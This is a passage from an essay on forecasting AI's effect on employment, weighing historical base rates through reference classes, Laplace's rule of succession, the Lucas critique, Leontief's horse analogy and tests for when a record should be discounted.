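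Suppose an economist expects AI to lower the employment rate by 10 percentage points, while past technologies left it unchanged on average. Nobody has a good record of forecasting these effects, so r might be 0.2, which reduces the forecast to a fall of 2 points. The economist can be quite sure that AI is unusual and still make a forecast close to the historical average.

Kahneman and Tversky thought some problems had no usable reference class, such as predicting the date of a cure for leukaemia. They suggested that changing the question sometimes helps. For example, the cost of a novel product has no obvious precedent, but the percentage by which development projects overrun their budgets does.

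It might be better to ask how much of the lost employment had come back after a given time than whether technology created more jobs than it destroyed. This measure would let us compare machines with imports and mine closures, and by it the record looks more mixed. Young women's employment held up in cities that lost their telephone operator jobs, but the employment rate in places that competed with Chinese imports had not recovered 19 years after the shock began.

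### Which past cases count?

Any event belongs to many classes, and the base rate depends on which one the forecaster uses. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. AI belongs to the classes of new technologies, machines that replace a kind of labour, and shocks to office work. Most new technologies have left national employment intact, but the machines that replaced horses left them little work.

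The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the reference class problem affects everyone who assigns a probability, not only people who define probability as a frequency, because they all have to decide which facts to take as given.

Forecasters who make many predictions can check which reference classes work best. An insurer with a million drivers can find out whether age predicts accidents better than postcode does. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem in this way but can't solve it for an individual case. Economists have only one AI transition to predict, so they can't compare reference classes as the insurer does.

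*Learning What is Similar* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2018) describes how people might sensibly use past cases, giving more weight to those that resemble the new one and learning from experience which resemblances matter. For instance, someone who finds that wars have disrupted trade similarly whatever the decade will stop giving weight to the decade. But there have been only a handful of technological transitions, too few to show whether speed, breadth or the kind of work replaced matters most.

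The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that tests of the outside view used new cases that closely resembled old ones. This year's Christmas shopping is much like last year's, but the invention of the internet is not much like the invention of agriculture. When two people choose different reference classes and each appeals to the outside view, they have no way to settle the argument. Yudkowsky called this "reference class tennis", according to LessWrong Wiki's *Outside view*.

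### What five out of five is worth

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a simple rule for turning a short record into a probability. If s of n past cases turned out favourably, the chance that the next one will is:

(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so that a short run of successes doesn't imply certainty. If technology has transformed work five times and employment recovered each time, the rule gives a 6/7 chance, or about 86 percent, that it will recover next time.

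| Assumption about the record | Chance that employment recovers next time |
|---|---|
| Five separate cases, all favourable | 6/7 = 86% |
| The five overlap so much that they count as two | 3/4 = 75% |
| Hand spinning is a sixth case, and employment did not recover | 6/8 = 75% |
| Five favourable cases, but a 30% chance that AI is a different kind of case | 0.7 × 86% + 0.3 × 50% = 75% |
| Two favourable cases, and the same 30% chance | 0.7 × 75% + 0.3 × 50% = 68% |

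The first row assumes that every transition had the same chance of success, that one outcome didn't influence another, and that all values of that chance were equally plausible before considering the record, which means starting from 50 percent. An economist who trusts the theory of compensation mechanisms would start with a higher estimate and end with a higher one.

Counting five cases as two is a crude way to allow for overlap, and the right number could be three or four. Historians dispute the reading of the evidence used in the row for hand spinning.

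The 30 percent is a judgement, and so is the 50 percent for a new kind of case, which represents complete ignorance. If the chance of recovery in a new kind of case is 10 percent, the figure in the fourth row falls to 63 percent. If it is 90 percent, the figure rises to 87 percent. These numbers are not forecasts. They show that reasonable doubts lower the chance of recovery implied by a perfect record to somewhere between two-thirds and three-quarters, well short of either certainty or a prediction of disaster.

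Laplace applied the rule to the chance that the sun would rise tomorrow, and added that anyone who understood why it rises would be much more confident. Knowing the cause can also reduce confidence. By Laplace's rule, a lake that has frozen in each of the past 50 winters has a 98 percent chance of freezing this winter, but that is no longer a useful estimate if a power station has just started discharging warm water into the lake.

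### When the causes change

The power station is an example of a structural break, a change in the process that produced past data. After such a change, the old pattern may not hold. The economist Robert Lucas explained in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) how a government can cause a structural break by relying on the old pattern.

Economic models of the time contained a Phillips curve, a link between higher inflation and lower unemployment. They implied that a government could keep unemployment permanently lower by accepting permanently higher inflation. In Lucas's example, sellers see the price of their own product before they know what has happened to prices in general. When their price rises, they take part of the rise as a sign of demand for their product, and they produce more. Put simply:

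output above normal = k × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose each percentage point of inflation above what people expect raises output by 0.5 percent, and people expect 2 percent inflation. A year of 4 percent inflation then raises output by 1 percent. As long as inflation averages 2 percent, the data show a dependable link between inflation and output. But if the government holds inflation at 4 percent, people come to expect 4 percent, and output returns to normal. Anyone who used the old data to choose a policy would have been misled, even though the data were accurate.

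Lucas was writing about policy and mentioned technological change only in a footnote, as a separate reason why economic relationships drift. Applying his argument to machines is therefore an extension, but one version stays close to the original. Employment recovered after past alarms partly because governments raised demand and schools prepared farmers' children for office work. If officials conclude from the record that employment always recovers, and so do less of both, their trust in the record may make it a less reliable guide.

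The footnote suggests another reason for caution. Lucas thought that technological change probably shifted economic relationships like a random walk, in which unpredictable yearly changes accumulate. The typical forecast error then grows with the square root of time. If it is 1 point after a year, it is 5 points after 25 years. Past relationships could therefore predict employment in 2027 quite well and still be a poor guide to 2050. Lucas likewise warned that a model's success in short-term forecasting was no evidence for its long-run conclusions.

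### Workers and horses

Wassily Leontief, who won the 1973 Nobel prize in economics, liked to use horses as an example of a good record that ended. According to Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015), the number of horses and mules in America grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as the railway and the telegraph spread. Cars and tractors then replaced them, and by 1960 only three million were left. The counts up to 1900 gave no sign that the engine was coming. If they rose in all six decades before 1900, Laplace's rule would have given a 7/8 chance of another rise.

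Other statistics were misleading. Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, pointed out that the harvest per horse rose while tractors were replacing horses. If a district harvests 1,000 tonnes with 100 horses, and later harvests the same amount with 20 horses and some tractors, output per horse rises from 10 tonnes to 50, even though farmers need fewer horses. Leontief made the same point about telephone operators, whose "productivity" would become infinite when the company dismissed the last one.

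Leontief also used horses to show the limits of accepting less pay. In a 1983 article quoted in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016), he wrote that a farmer couldn't put off buying a tractor by feeding the horses less. If a horse needs 60 pence of oats a day to live and a tractor does its work for 50 pence, cutting the horse's rations won't save it. Wicksell's mechanism, in which people regain work by accepting lower pay, likewise fails when the pay required is too low to live on.

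Brynjolfsson and McAfee gave several reasons why people might not lose their work to machines as horses did. One was that people could do many things that machines couldn't, such as clearing a restaurant table, setting goals and having useful new ideas. They expected this to remain true for at least a decade, which ended in 2025. AI systems now plan long projects and propose new ideas, so the mental part of this argument has weakened much more than the physical part.

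They thought the strongest reason was that people want some services from other people. Restrepo replied that a good enough machine would cap the pay for such work. His argument is more persuasive for some services than for others.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee's other replies concern income more than work. They point out that people can own machines, vote and revolt. They cite Alaska, whose voters set up a fund that pays residents a share of the state's oil money. It paid $1,884 each in 2014, which is useful but far less than a year's wages. A larger dividend could keep people comfortable without jobs, but it would not show that employment recovers.

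Leontief had already made part of this reply, writing in 1979 that "human beings are not horses", because they can reason and vote. Leontief wanted shorter working weeks and public support for incomes, and cited an Iowa farm family that worked fewer hours than its grandparents but lived better because it owned the machinery. Conversable Economist objects that about 90 percent of the family's neighbours had left farming in the meantime. The family's prosperity shows that ownership can benefit those who have it, but Brynjolfsson and McAfee quote an estimate that the poorer half of a society generally owns little more than 5 percent of its wealth.

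According to the newspaper column *Jobs threatened by machines* (2016), most economists still rejected the comparison between workers and horses, although their consensus had begun to weaken. Horses are only one case, so they can't show that workers will probably be replaced. They do show that demand for a kind of labour can collapse with a new technology even after growing through several earlier ones.

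### Five tests for discounting a record

A historical base rate deserves less weight when it rests on few cases, or on cases with a common cause. Displaced farm workers found jobs largely because factories were growing. Counting the move from farms to factories as one success for farm machinery and another for electrified factories therefore partly counts the same event twice.

A historical base rate also deserves less weight when the measure is too coarse to detect the harm, meaning that the number would not have moved even if the harm had happened. For example, two employment rates taken 25 years apart can't be evidence that displaced telephone operators were fine, because school-leavers who found other jobs would have hidden the operators' losses.

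A change in the underlying causes is the strongest reason to discount a historical record, and the easiest to abuse. Anyone making this argument has to name the condition the old pattern depended on and show that it has failed, without using the predicted disaster as proof. A feeling that computers are somehow different doesn't meet that standard, whereas a measured change in the temperature of the water entering a lake could.

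A historical pattern may not hold when change is faster or larger than it was in the period people observed. The retirement rate roughly limits how fast an occupation can shrink without layoffs. If careers last 40 years, about 2.5 percent of workers retire each year, so an occupation that hires nobody can shrink at that rate. The number of American farmers and farm workers fell by about 3 percent a year between 1947 and 1964, just beyond that limit, and many of those who left ended up poor in cities. If an occupation shrank by 10 percent a year, retirements would cover only a quarter of the losses.

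Early data count against a historical base rate when they differ from what the old pattern would have produced. English bootmaking adjusted as fewer young people entered the trade, so a similar decline in another shrinking trade fits that pattern. The pattern would be broken if those young people could not find other work. A slump can also look like a break in the pattern, as it did when Leontief wrote in 1982 of a "chronic increase in unemployment".

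Failing these tests makes a forecast more uncertain, but it doesn't make mass unemployment the likely outcome. Even someone certain that AI is a new kind of case gets a 50 percent chance of employment recovering from the calculation above. To go lower, they need positive evidence that it won't recover.

### The tests in 1964, 1995 and 2026

| Reason to discount the record | Automation in 1964 | Trade in 1995 | AI in 2026 |
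|---|---|---|---|
| Few or dependent cases | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measure too coarse | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Conditions for recovery no longer hold | No | Doubtful | Weakening |
| Speed or scale outside the past range | Slightly | Not yet | Adoption yes, job losses no |
| Early data depart from the pattern | Seemed to | No | Possibly, for young workers |

A 1964 letter to President Johnson warned of "almost unlimited productive capacity". Productivity was growing faster than before the war, but capacity was far from unlimited. Computers could only follow explicit rules, so plenty of work remained for people. The tax cut showed that weak demand could explain the rise in unemployment, which had looked like a departure from the historical pattern. The record was short, but there was little reason to think that it no longer applied.

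Economists in 1995 had a good record of growing trade behind them, though much of the post-war growth in trade had been between rich countries. Their main mistake was to measure the effects of trade by national wages for broad groups, which would barely change if a furniture town were ruined. They also assumed that workers moved easily between regions, and evidence against that had appeared by 2000.

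The test of scale would not have revealed the danger in 1995, when imports from developing countries were still small, but it would have ten years later. The tests are therefore useful only if people repeat them, as Krugman did in 2008 when he warned that the trade data were out of date.

The strongest reason to discount the historical record for AI is that machines can now do much of the mental work that people used to move into after losing jobs to technology, which weakens a condition for recovery. The evidence on speed is mixed, since workers have taken up AI faster than any earlier technology, but the most exposed American occupations are not yet shrinking overall.

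The early data are mixed too. Other jobs have replaced most, but not all, of the work that young Americans lost in occupations exposed to AI. This departs slightly from the old pattern, and AI is only one possible cause.

The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed gave rapid AI progress by 2030 a 14 percent chance. If only rapid progress would make AI a new kind of case, the 86 percent falls to 81. The same economists gave moderate or rapid progress a 61 percent chance, so if moderate progress is also enough, the figure falls to 64. Two economists who accept the same history and the same odds for the technology can therefore differ by 17 points because they disagree about which cases belong in the reference class.

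Anyone who devises tests after learning how the 1964 and 1995 episodes ended will tend to choose tests that give the right answer for those episodes. The tests' success there is therefore only weak support for applying them to AI.

### The case for trusting the record anyway

Predictions that this time would be different have usually been wrong. The alarms of the 1930s, the 1960s and the years around 1980 all proved false, and so far Rifkin's of 1995 has too. By Laplace's rule, four false alarms out of four give a 5/6 chance that the next is false. But these alarms cover much of the same history as the five favourable transitions, so they can't be added to them as independent evidence. The magazine Commonweal invoked the boy who cried wolf, asking whether so many false predictions had lulled people into assuming that all such predictions would be false. A run of false alarms can't rule out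 a true one, because the record would look the same until the year before it.

A better defence of the historical base rate is that people can argue from a mechanism to almost any conclusion. Ricardo thought the harm from machinery was as certain as geometry, and McCulloch had thought the opposite impossible to doubt. Leontief wrote in 1982 that machines were taking over "the functions of the human nervous system", and that computers were moving from simple to increasingly complex mental tasks. That describes 2026 quite well. But American unemployment was above 10 percent when the article appeared and later fell below 5.5 percent several times, while inequality grew. Even a correct mechanism may not show when its effects will arrive, and an economist who had dropped the historical record because of Leontief's argument would have been wrong about employment for at least four decades.

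Vivid stories make people more likely to neglect base rates. In *The outside view*, Collins describes an experiment in which people chose between a control treatment that worked half the time and an alternative. Only 39 percent chose the alternative when it had a 90 percent success rate but came with a discouraging anecdote, while 78 percent chose it when it had a 30 percent success rate and an encouraging anecdote. An economist who has just watched an AI agent do a week's research in an afternoon has seen something real, but it is also a vivid anecdote that could sway them more than it should.

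One objection to Kahneman and Tversky's method is that it almost never predicts an exceptional outcome. They replied that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptions only by wrongly predicting many others. Suppose that 5 of every 100 new technologies break the old pattern. A good judge spots 4 of the 5 but also wrongly flags one in five of the remaining 95, or 19. Only 4 of the judge's 23 warnings are right.

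The forecasts in the survey by Karger and colleagues also stay close to precedent. Even if AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030, the economists expected the United States in 2050 to have growth rates it saw in the post-war boom and labour force participation rates it saw in the decades before most women took paid jobs. The forecasts alone don't show whether this is sensible caution or what Kahneman and Tversky called anchoring, in which people start from a familiar number and adjust too little.

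But a low probability is not a reason to ignore a danger. Kahneman and Tversky also noted that good decisions often depend more on the possible extremes than on the best estimate. If 4 of 23 warnings are right and preparing is a small burden compared with the harm, it may be worth preparing after every warning.

### What should restore confidence?

Steady employment is weak evidence while few firms rely on AI, because almost everyone expects it, whether or not they think AI will break the historical pattern. For example, if we start with a 30 percent chance that AI is a new kind of case, steady employment over the next few years might be 95 percent likely if the old pattern holds and 80 percent likely if it doesn't. Seeing it would lower the chance that AI is a new kind of case only from 30 percent to 27. Once most firms have reorganised their work around AI, steady employment might be 90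 percent likely under the old pattern and 20 percent likely otherwise, and seeing it would lower the chance from 30 percent to 9. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a few years of steady employment before firms widely adopt AI should reassure people less than they probably will.

The most informative statistic would be the employment rate of people aged 25 to 54, which mostly avoids the effects of longer schooling and retirement. It should hold steady across a whole business cycle, in a country where AI does a large share of office work. Hours and pay matter too, since a steady rate could also mean that people had accepted worse jobs.

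Evidence about new tasks would bear more directly on the cause. After several generations of better models, researchers could return to the Danish workplaces and see whether people still check the chatbots' output or AI does that too. They could also compare what graduates who entered exposed fields after 2022 earn at 30 with what earlier classes earned at that age.

A recession would provide the clearest test, as the slow growth before 1964 eventually did. Firms often reorganise when sales fall. If they rehire in the occupations most exposed to AI once spending recovers, weak demand was probably the main problem, and the old record would deserve more trust. If spending recovers and other occupations grow but those jobs don't return, economists would next need to check whether the people who held them, and the young people who would have, are working elsewhere.
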